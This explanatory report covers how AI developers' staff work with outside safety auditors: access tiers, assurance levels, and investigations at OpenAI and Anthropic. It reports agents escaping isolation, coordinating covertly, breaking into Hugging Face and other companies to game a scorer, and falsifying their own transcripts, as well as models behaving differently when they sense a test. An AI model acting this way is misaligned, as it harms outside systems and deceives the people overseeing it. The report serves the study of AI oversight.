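# How AI developers' staff cooperate with external safety auditors

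## Who are the outside auditors, and what do they need from a developer's staff?

In an AI safety audit, people outside an AI company examine whether its models and working practices are as safe as it claims. Developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the evidence is inside the company, including unreleased models, internal test results, records of who decided what, and what engineers remember about their reasons. How much of it auditors see depends on how much the developer's staff hand over, explain and make time for.

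The terms are new, and people in the field use them loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how such audits should work, defines them carefully. It defines an evaluation as measuring or analysing properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it, verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and an audit as doing both using deep access to non-public information. An external evaluator is therefore an outside body that tests a developer's models or safeguards. An auditor checks the developer's safety claims and practices against evidence or a standard, though people also use the word for outside reviewers in general.

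### Four kinds of outside work

The most familiar kind of outside audit is testing a model before its release, and several specialised groups do this. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures, among other things, how long a task a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research tests for deception, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tests for expert knowledge of virology, and the security firm Irregular tests for hacking ability. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues credit these two bodies with finding safety problems that developers then fixed.

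According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gives outside testers early versions of a model, selected internal results and, where the test needs it, versions with fewer safeguards. Several groups have also read the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts or answers. OpenAI also brings in individual experts. For GPT-5, it asked a panel to try their own biological scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, one trained to answer any request, and to score how much the answers would help a novice.

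A second kind of audit starts from the developer's own risk report, which explains why the company considers a model safe enough to use. The reviewer looks for flaws in the argument and evidence, without necessarily repeating the experiments. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and by October 2026 it had reviewed several of the company's risk reports, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

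OpenAI took the same route for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and retrain. A malicious user might retrain them to help with a biological or cyber attack. Checking this took large-scale training runs that few outsiders could afford, so OpenAI did the runs itself and asked outsiders to criticise the method. Over several weeks, its staff shared records of test runs, explained the retraining procedure and collected recommendations. OpenAI reports that the feedback changed the final procedure, and that it published its reasons whenever it turned down a suggestion.

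Some outside auditors investigate incidents. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examined how OpenAI's software agents came to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR proposes to investigate such cases by reading transcripts of what the models did, interviewing employees, and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Staff serve as witnesses in these investigations, and sometimes their own decisions are in question.

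Auditing a company's practices against a standard is the least developed of the four. The auditor looks at the organisation as a whole and compares what it does with its published safety policy, the law, or good industry practice. Brundage and colleagues concluded that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist in December 2025, because outsiders mostly tested models and seldom looked at risk governance or safety culture.

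Commercial firms have since entered the field. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture, working through its AI business Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator, an external evaluator who works inside the developer's offices or systems for a period. The research group Transluce has worked on the rules for outside testing. AEF-1, a standard whose first author is Transluce's Conrad Stosz, sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations, including enough technical access to assess what is being tested.

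### Access to the model and to what surrounds it

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the kinds of access an auditor can have, and later writers have largely kept its terms. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to a model and reads the outputs, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's inner workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything: the weights (the numbers set by training), the activations (the values that pass through the network as it handles an input), the gradients (which show how small changes to the weights would alter the result), and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). "De facto white-box" access lets the auditor run any analysis on the model but not copy its weights.

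Outside-the-box access covers everything except the model. Casper and colleagues list methods, source code, documentation, training data, deployment details, and findings from internal tests. This kind of access depends most on staff, because an engineer can grant white-box access by changing permissions, but somebody has to find the right document, judge whether it is current, and explain its abbreviations. In Casper and colleagues' comparison, an auditor with full white-box access but no outside-the-box access cannot assess the developer's methods or data.

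They give several reasons not to rely on black-box tests. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Such tests have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour) and other rare failures. A tester who sees only the final output cannot tell whether a behaviour comes from the model or from the filters around it. And a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

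Industry has argued against direct access to source code. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system, such as input and output testing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box testing should be the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system, works whatever the system's design, and shows how the system would behave in practice. Auditors can accept this minimum and still ask for more access, so the two papers disagree less than their emphases suggest. However, testing shows how a system would behave in practice only if the model behaves the same way under test as it does in use, an assumption that has weakened since 2024.

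### How a model without its context can mislead

Suppose an external evaluator asks an unreleased model how to make a virus spread more easily, and the model gives a vague, useless reply. The model may lack the knowledge, or the developer may have told it to avoid the topic in the system prompt, a text that is placed before every conversation and that users normally do not see. The reply may look exactly the same either way, but in the second case the model still has the knowledge, and a user who gets round the instruction will find it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) use a similar case in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* to explain why evaluators need the system prompt. The engineer who set up the test version could tell the evaluator in one sentence whether there was such an instruction, which hundreds of further questions to the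 model might not reveal.

Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when someone misjudges a whole company's risk by looking at only one part of it. Auditors may examine a well-behaved flagship product while the company runs a riskier research model internally. They may test a configuration that the developer changes a week later by relaxing a filter or giving the model a new tool. Components that are safe individually may be unsafe together. Or the public interface may be well defended while the storage that holds the model's weights is vulnerable to theft. In each case, someone draws a wrong conclusion from a correct test result. Only people inside the company know which other models exist, what changed after the test, and where the weights are.

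A newer difficulty is evaluation awareness, in which a model behaves differently when its reasoning treats the situation as a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment, run with OpenAI, in which researchers edited the written reasoning of its model o3. Removing remarks about a possible test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Auditors cannot run this experiment with ordinary black-box access.

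Auditors who read only a model's chain of thought can miss signs that the model suspects it is being tested. When Anthropic's staff examined the activations of their model Mythos Preview, they found signs of evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% in what the model wrote. Outside testers mostly lack this access to activations. Apollo Research therefore asks developers to give external evaluators access equivalent to whatever internal evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that the external evaluators do not need it. Apollo has an interest in arguing for more access because its own work depends on it, but the figures come from a joint project with one developer and from the internal analysis of another.

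### Documents, interviews and time

Auditors who look beyond what a model can do need documents and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues list incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs and accounts of how the company used its computing power. They want auditors to interview staff both to check what the documents say and to learn what nobody wrote down. An interview may reveal, for example, that one team has a habit of cutting corners that doesn't appear in the records. They also argue that an auditor must know who is responsible for what, how a document came about, and what incentives its writers faced, since these facts indicate how far to trust the rest of the evidence.

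Charnock and colleagues divide the information useful for testing dangerous capabilities into four groups: training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety measures. A developer can disclose a little or a lot in each group. On internal evaluations, the least it can do is answer yes or no. OpenAI, for example, gave METR an attestation, or formal confirmation, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results. A fuller disclosure describes the methods, sample sizes and margins of error, and the fullest includes complete reports and transcripts. With transcripts, the evaluator does not have to take the developer's answer on trust, and may find that the model scored badly because the company's own test was poor.

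Time is the third thing auditors ask for, and developers have given them little of it. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments developers can sign, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. The external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues observe that in so little time, evaluators can run the tests they already have and catch obvious problems, but they usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat a run that failed.

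Longer access takes more of the developer's staff time as well as more calendar time. Staff have to supervise the visitors, set up secure systems for them and answer their questions. Charnock and colleagues point out that the company may have few people who know how to do this, and that they are busy. They suggest common standards, so that each engagement does not require a new negotiation, and a named liaison to coordinate the work.

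### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Two proposals from January 2026 turn these requests into scales. Charnock and colleagues wrote theirs to specify what "appropriate" access means in practice, because the Code of Practice states that outside evaluators should have it but doesn't define it.

At Access Level 1 (AL1), the evaluator has black-box access to the model and its chain of thought, can try earlier versions and a helpful-only version, and can turn the safety filters on and off. Staff provide the system prompt, an outline of what the training data includes and excludes, a description of the safeguards with performance figures, and assertions about their own test runs, including any conflicting results. At AL2, the evaluator can also fine-tune the model and see word probabilities, and staff describe in writing, in detail, how they conducted their evaluations. At AL3, the evaluator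 has white-box access, and staff share the full internal reports and transcripts, the composition of the training data, and the rules on which employees may use which systems. The evaluator gets at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and more at AL3.

Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring at least AL1, though other readings are possible, and they think developers can reach AL2 today. They found no case in which external evaluators had tried white-box methods on a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private), but they worked from public information, so private arrangements may differ. Their scale covers what staff disclose about a model, but none of its levels includes an interview.

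Brundage and colleagues propose a scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AAL), that includes interviews. Here "assurance" means the confidence that an audit's conclusion deserves. People in the field also use the word for a developer's explicit statement to an auditor that certain facts are true, and the lowest level relies heavily on such statements.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What staff supply | What can still escape the auditor |
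|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Written assurances, an organisation chart and a list of key people; interviews on governance and reporting lines | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Safety documents, decision records, past incidents and samples of logs; interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams | Problems outside the sampled areas, long-running concealment |
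| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision the auditor picks; interviews with all relevant staff; continuous access to internal messages on safety and security | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access for several independent teams; interviews and site inspections at short notice | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of |

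The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 changes the role of staff most. At AAL-1, staff sign the company's statements, and the auditor takes them largely at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor uses those statements as a guide to where to look and reruns a sample of the company's own evaluations. The auditor also asks people in different departments how decisions are really made and compares their answers with written policy, so staff must be ready for colleagues and records to contradict what they signed. These checks can support the conclusion that the company followed its own release procedure for a given model.

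Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of the most capable systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at AAL-1. They call AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. They describe the costs as loose estimates, and the last column of the table reflects their judgement rather than trial results. Their many co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who would carry out such audits and so have both experience of what goes wrong and a stake in what the paper recommends.

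### What more access buys

People have argued about whether more access makes for better audits more than they have measured it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measure part of this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by simulating the auditor. They train a small neural network, the probe, to carry out an audit task, and vary three things: how many layers of the audited model the probe can see (access), how many queries it can make (data), and how large the probe itself is (computing power). Testing every combination shows which ones give equally good audits, and so how much of one resource can replace another.

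Their first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, across 1,650 small models built for the purpose. Seeing inside the models helped little. More access cut the average error in the estimated gap by 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries, given a reasonably large probe, cut it by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs can measure it directly.

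The second task, which bears more directly on cooperation, simulates a developer who cheats. When asked for the model's response to one input, the developer sometimes returns the response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Goyal and colleagues score detection on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1.0 is perfect. A probe that saw only the model's final prediction stayed at about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. Access to the raw number behind the prediction raised the score by 0.08, the layer nearest the output added a further 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer between them added almost nothing. Beyond about 100 queries per model, extra data added little. In this set-up, a black-box auditor cannot tell an honest developer from a dishonest one, even by making more queries.

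For the third task, they tested whether the probe could tell lies from honest replies in four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one hidden layer raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer raised it by 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. The exception was Mistral, where extra data could make up for missing layers. A more serious caveat is that probes that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on averaged 0.67 on other kinds, and for some of these, extra access or extra data lowered the score.

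These results come from particular probes on three tasks, two of which use toy models with five input variables, so they prove nothing general about audits. The scores are also lower bounds, since a better method might do more with the same resources. Within those limits, developers are right that outputs are enough for some questions, but outputs are not enough for the one where the auditor has reason to doubt the developer. Auditors who ask for everything may gain little beyond the first layer.

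Charnock and colleagues argued that model access, information and time do not appear to replace one another. Goyal and colleagues studied a different set of resources and found that more of one can sometimes make up for less of another, though how much depends on the task. They suggest adding internal documents, deployment logs and the length of the audit to later versions of the grid. They did not vary interviews with staff, so how much an hour with an engineer helps is still a matter of judgement.

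### From informal tests to work on site

Outside testing of the most capable models began with very few people. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years as a researcher. She told TIME, in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, that a neutral third party should develop evaluations, and that she would be more effective outside OpenAI because she was one of its most openly critical employees. The group she founded, ARC Evals, became METR in December 2023. Its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude ran under non-disclosure agreements. The testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the version OpenAI released, and METR did not count the work as an audit. Casper and colleagues reported in January 2024 that developers still did most evaluation of unreleased and proprietary models in-house and chose what to publish. As far as the public record showed, the outsiders they invited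 had black-box access and limited documentation, such as model cards (short summaries of a model's properties). Later that year Google let outside groups turn down or switch off the safety filters on a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but these groups also had only black-box access.

In 2025 a few evaluators gained deeper access, with chains of thought to read, attestations from staff and, in METR's case, a developer's risk report to review. But Brundage and colleagues found in December 2025 that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. During 2026 outsiders began to work on developers' premises. Goyal and colleagues note that the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in worked at OpenAI's offices. In October Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had employee-level access, meaning close to the same access to systems, documents and colleagues as its own risk staff. Infobae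 also mentions company computers and office space. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a firm that analyses the inner workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's list of what these assessors may receive according to need, ranging from source code and training data to discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work.

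## What happened when outsiders investigated incidents inside developers?

The most detailed public record of a developer's staff working with outside investigators concerns an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's software agents. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when about 1,200 agents it had meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to try to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work.

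METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) contains the findings of the investigation that followed and a log of what the investigators asked for, what OpenAI gave them and when, and how their understanding changed. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

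### What METR proposed and what OpenAI agreed to

On 28 July, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate incidents like this one, which The Decoder summarised in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wanted investigators to establish what happened, including which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents reasoned, whether they deceived people, and whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also wanted them to look for causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and to assess whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with that.

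Investigators would need complete transcripts and interviews with staff. They would also need to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, and search the training data for similar episodes. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thought a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

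The agreement that METR and OpenAI reached the next day was of the narrower kind. It allowed two days on OpenAI's premises and seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use, only under test, or never meant for release?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
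5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did separate copies of the models work together, and how?
7. Did the nature of the ExploitGym exercise contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, and the answer was yes. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break in the way the instructions require, and METR found that agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. The seventh question was fair, but it was also the most likely to trace part of the cause to the exercise itself rather than to OpenAI's models or safeguards.

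The agreement left out everything about causes that METR had proposed to investigate. Investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have gone further. The parties also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

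OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. METR could not check the first claim because it was out of scope. The second has better support, because Hugging Face also reported cutting off the agents that day and the transcripts are consistent with this. OpenAI had also said in a public talk that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and went on compromising its own systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not examine either.

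These dates also affected how far METR could trust the evidence from that period. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. It said that agents had by then gained administrator rights over machines running the system that held the board, and could probably have changed or deleted messages. METR thought it unlikely that they had done so, but did not check because it had no transcripts from those days.

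Some OpenAI staff volunteered information to the investigators. Several researchers said that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. Another pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they took assignments from one another. METR published both remarks, but the scope of the agreement kept it from following up on either.

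### Three visits instead of one

The investigators ended up making three visits, totalling six days, because the data they received on the first visit could not support firm conclusions.

| Visit | Transcripts to hand | Entries from the message board | Limit on automated reading, in tokens (word fragments) a minute | What METR could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | 40 million | Nothing with confidence |
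| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | 180 million | The main kinds of message and how agents reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | 400 million | Who wrote and read most messages, how the joint projects unfolded, and that agents had falsified some records |

OpenAI's staff chose the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. The investigators learned how this search worked only on their second visit. This kind of search finds the agents most plainly involved in the attack but may miss those who helped in other ways, so the transcripts it selects don't represent the whole group well.

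On 3 August, after the first visit, METR sent OpenAI a detailed but optional request for broader data. METR offered to proceed with the data it had if the published report made the gaps clear. OpenAI accepted, saying that the full data would take substantial extra time to prepare. It also invited the investigators back to ask how staff had assembled the existing data.

In its next draft, on 7 August, METR warned that the transcripts probably covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI's staff repeated METR's check on a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30%. When OpenAI returned its comments on 12 August, it reported this figure and said it had collected a more complete set of transcripts. METR sent a revised request the next day, and OpenAI replied on 14 August that it could meet most of it.

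The new set contained 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. OpenAI selected them with a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board during the incident. METR estimated that it then had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

OpenAI offered to provide the fuller data nine days after deciding to proceed without it. METR writes that OpenAI arranged the third visit to address the limitations noted in the second draft, which suggests that the prospect of publishing those limitations helped, though the staff may simply have needed the time. An auditor with no right to describe the gaps in its evidence would have had less leverage.

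### What the later data changed

METR made its most serious finding on concealment, part of its answer to question five, only on its third visit. An earlier automated search for deception had missed cases in which agents falsified their own transcripts to show a different command from the one they had run. The investigators noticed some examples during the third visit, designed a new search, and found at least 96 transcripts with clear evidence of this, about 7% of the total. All the cases they saw were small tests.

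The wider set also allowed METR to trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them. Until then, it had been guessing at some of the context. For example, the investigators had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a large project. They learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many others. The estimate of about 700 attackers also comes from the full set. It could not have come from 285 transcripts, because each transcript covers only one agent.

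METR ran twelve automated searches across all the transcripts, but even six days was not enough time to read much of the output on joint projects, team structures or evasion of security checks. In one episode, which METR added after leaving the premises, an agent appears to agree to sacrifice its own task for the group. METR could not say for certain whether the agent had done so.

### What staff provided

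The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, about eight of them during the first visit. They asked for people who were investigating the incident themselves, and questioned them about the agents' behaviour and how staff had assembled the data. METR describes these researchers as forthcoming, and thanks them for making time at short notice in an unusually busy period. Answering was probably easier because the investigation did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards or the decisions of the people responsible for them.

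Staff also did technical work for the investigators, who had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for each dataset. The message board was part of a data store with about 20 million entries. METR worked directly with 1.2 million of them, and an OpenAI researcher went through the rest with the investigators to confirm that they did not look like deliberate messages. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, and OpenAI considered it infeasible to reconstruct them in the time available. METR estimated the times instead, and staff looked up the true times of 20 actions so that METR could test its method. The estimates for those 20 actions were accurate to within a few minutes.

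The investigators could not query the main model. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI calls HPIM ("highly-persistent internal model"). OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted HPIM after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may well have been a sensible safety measure, but it meant that METR could not rerun the exercise under other conditions, as its July proposal recommends, and had to infer the agents' motives from what they had written at the time.

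METR also depended on OpenAI for a tool to analyze the transcripts. These were often many millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, read them and report back. Filters against hacking content interfered at first, until OpenAI provided a version of the model without them. OpenAI also raised the limits on how much text the model could process, tenfold by the third visit, which METR found very helpful.

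GPT-5.6 Sol had itself made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that it made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it described plainly malicious behaviour without making clear that it was malicious. METR noticed no lies but could not rule them out. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they admit they had to defer substantially to the model. They could not have covered so much material in six days without it, so their reliance on a doubtful tool was partly a result of the short visits.

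### Drafts and redactions

METR submitted six versions of the report between 1 and 21 August, and OpenAI sent back four rounds of comments or redactions. They had agreed at the outset that METR could describe the broad scope and terms of the work, and that OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. When it did, both sides tried to agree on wording to show readers that something was missing. In a redaction summary statement at the top of the report, METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except at the places marked in the text.

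The marked redactions include some of the context on how OpenAI trained and used HPIM, and details of how often the agents' working environments reset. OpenAI cited intellectual property as the reason for both redactions. METR judged the reset details immaterial to understanding the incident.

OpenAI gave the same reason for limiting quotations from the agents' chains of thought. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw snippets, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR replaced some of the others with labeled paraphrases. It chose not to paraphrase at least one passage because it was unsure what the agent had meant and did not want to suggest more certainty than it had. Readers could have judged that passage's meaning for themselves if METR had been able to quote it.

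OpenAI commented on more than confidential information, and METR responded with corrections and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. OpenAI read every version of METR's report and also drew on the investigation for its own report, but METR did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it. Both reports were published on 26 August.

### Whether the investigation was independent

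METR concluded that OpenAI had been "very forthcoming" and that the exercise set an excellent precedent. In a footnote, it acknowledged that its account might be biased because it depends on good working relationships with developers and wants them to keep sharing information about incidents. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They still stood by their substantive conclusions.

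When the report came out, critics argued that OpenAI had dictated the terms. It had chosen the dates, agreed to only seven questions, denied METR access to the main model, and had the power to redact. It could also refuse METR access next time. Some said that no other industry would call such an investigation independent, and one argued that the investigators should have withdrawn publicly once they realised how much was out of scope. Critics also suspected that OpenAI would get credit for openness without being scrutinised. Others answered that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data, and that without the investigation the public would have had only the company's own account.

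METR and the critics were mostly judging different things. METR praised how staff behaved once the work began, and the log supports that praise. Staff answered questions, looked up timestamps, repeated METR's check and reported a result that showed their own data to be inadequate. The critics objected to the terms of the agreement, and METR's report confirms nearly every fact they relied on. A company's engineers can be helpful even when the agreement excludes the hardest questions.

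METR's praise is weaker evidence than its log because the people giving it say they hope to be invited back. The log is more persuasive because much of it is unflattering to METR or OpenAI, including the two weeks in which METR lacked most of the relevant transcripts. The report is well supported as an account of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but it offers little basis for judging OpenAI's safety practices, which the investigators had agreed not to assess.

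### The summer pilot at OpenAI

A second project was under way at OpenAI during the same weeks. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher there to test the system that monitors the company's own agents for misbehaviour. A Reuters report of 22 October, carried by CNA, describes the project as a pilot for embedded evaluations.

In some ways the access went deeper than in the Hugging Face investigation. The two researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak with some technical staff. But staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises. CNA notes that developers worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals, which would explain such precautions. An employee may speak less freely with a colleague in the room, though neither nonprofit has reported that this happened.

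OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared more than ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the evaluators had no right to reveal whether it had done so. They said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report, they said the pilot was never meant to give the public a full view of the monitoring system.

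A detailed list of weaknesses in a monitoring system would help anyone who wanted to evade it, which is a good reason to keep such a report private. Keeping the existence of redactions secret is harder to justify. A sentence disclosing that OpenAI had removed material, and whether that material mattered to the conclusions, would reveal no weakness. Without such a sentence, readers of the summary cannot tell whether they are seeing everything that METR and Redwood wanted to publish.

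METR has had better terms elsewhere. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could also redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. OpenAI had accepted a redaction summary statement for the Hugging Face report, so its own terms varied between two projects in the same summer.

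After METR and Redwood handed in their findings from the pilot, OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it had in use, but they had not verified this. They had examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. The company said the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards and would shape future work with outside evaluators.

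METR had done something similar at Anthropic earlier in the year. In a three-week exercise that METR lists under 26 March, one of its staff looked for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents.

### The inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

The Hugging Face attack led Anthropic's staff to review 141,006 of the company's own test sessions. They found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed this in July. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet.

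At the end of August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it was analysing the incidents in depth and planned to work with METR on an independent review. On 9 September it announced a fourth incident. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that the incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had missed a set of test sessions in its first review, and its staff found them in August.

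Nothing in this account suggests that Anthropic had hidden those sessions. But if an auditor had asked in July for every relevant transcript, staff would have handed over an incomplete set that they believed was complete, because even willing staff can share only the records they know about.

By September, METR had a signed agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic says it gives METR wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who "will be permitted to share confidential information". The initial term was eight weeks, and the two could agree to extend it.

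On each of these points, the terms are closer to METR's July proposal than OpenAI's were. Transcripts from a wider period would let investigators check whether the incidents are part of a pattern, which was out of scope at OpenAI. Eight weeks is within the range METR suggested for a full investigation. With explicit permission to share confidential information, employees don't have to guess what they may say. The public description leaves out whether METR can run the models involved, search their training data, or publish without Anthropic's approval. It also comes only from Anthropic, whereas METR has published its own account of the work at OpenAI.

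Counted from the announcement, the eight weeks ended on 4 November. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates showed no report on the inquiry. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the list also omits the August report on Hugging Face. The inquiry may have been extended or may have started after the announcement. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but those were a separate task.

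## How can information be kept from an auditor, and how can the auditor tell?

Withholding means that an auditor does not get information relevant to its task, for any reason, including an honest oversight like the one in Anthropic's first review of its test sessions. Concealment is withholding that is meant to keep the auditor from learning something. Whether a file was overlooked or hidden, it is usually easier to establish that it is missing than to establish why. Auditors can therefore start by working out what is missing, then ask why.

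### From open refusal to false statements

Staff can withhold information in at least eight ways. In the table, the ones that an auditor notices most easily come first.

| Form | What staff do | How it can be innocent | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Decline a request and say so | The material is a trade secret, or would help an attacker | The refusal |
| Narrow scope | Let the auditor examine only certain questions, dates, models or systems | The auditor has little time, or another inquiry covers the rest | The written agreement |
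| Late delivery | Hand material over when little time remains to study it | Somebody has to find, extract and clear it first | The dates of requests and deliveries |
| Too little time | Allow a visit or test period too short for the task | A release is near, or the team is busy | The auditor's list of unfinished checks |
| Selected sample | Choose which records the auditor sees | They pick what looks most relevant or is easiest to find | None in the sample; the selection method may reveal it |
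| Literal answer | Answer the exact question and leave out context that changes its meaning | They do not realise that the context matters | A mismatch with documents or with other people's accounts |
| Missing records | Never write something down, or delete it | Nobody thought to log it, or a routine clean-up removed it | Breaks in a sequence, or references to files that nobody can produce |
| False statement | Tell the auditor something untrue | They believe it | A contradiction with other evidence, if the auditor finds any |

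Staff can also use an open refusal, a limited scope or a late delivery to conceal something. A manager can refuse a request on a pretext, or set the scope to stop just short of a known problem. But in each case the auditor at least knows where the gap is and can tell readers about it. METR, for example, published which dates OpenAI excluded from the Hugging Face investigation and how late the data arrived.

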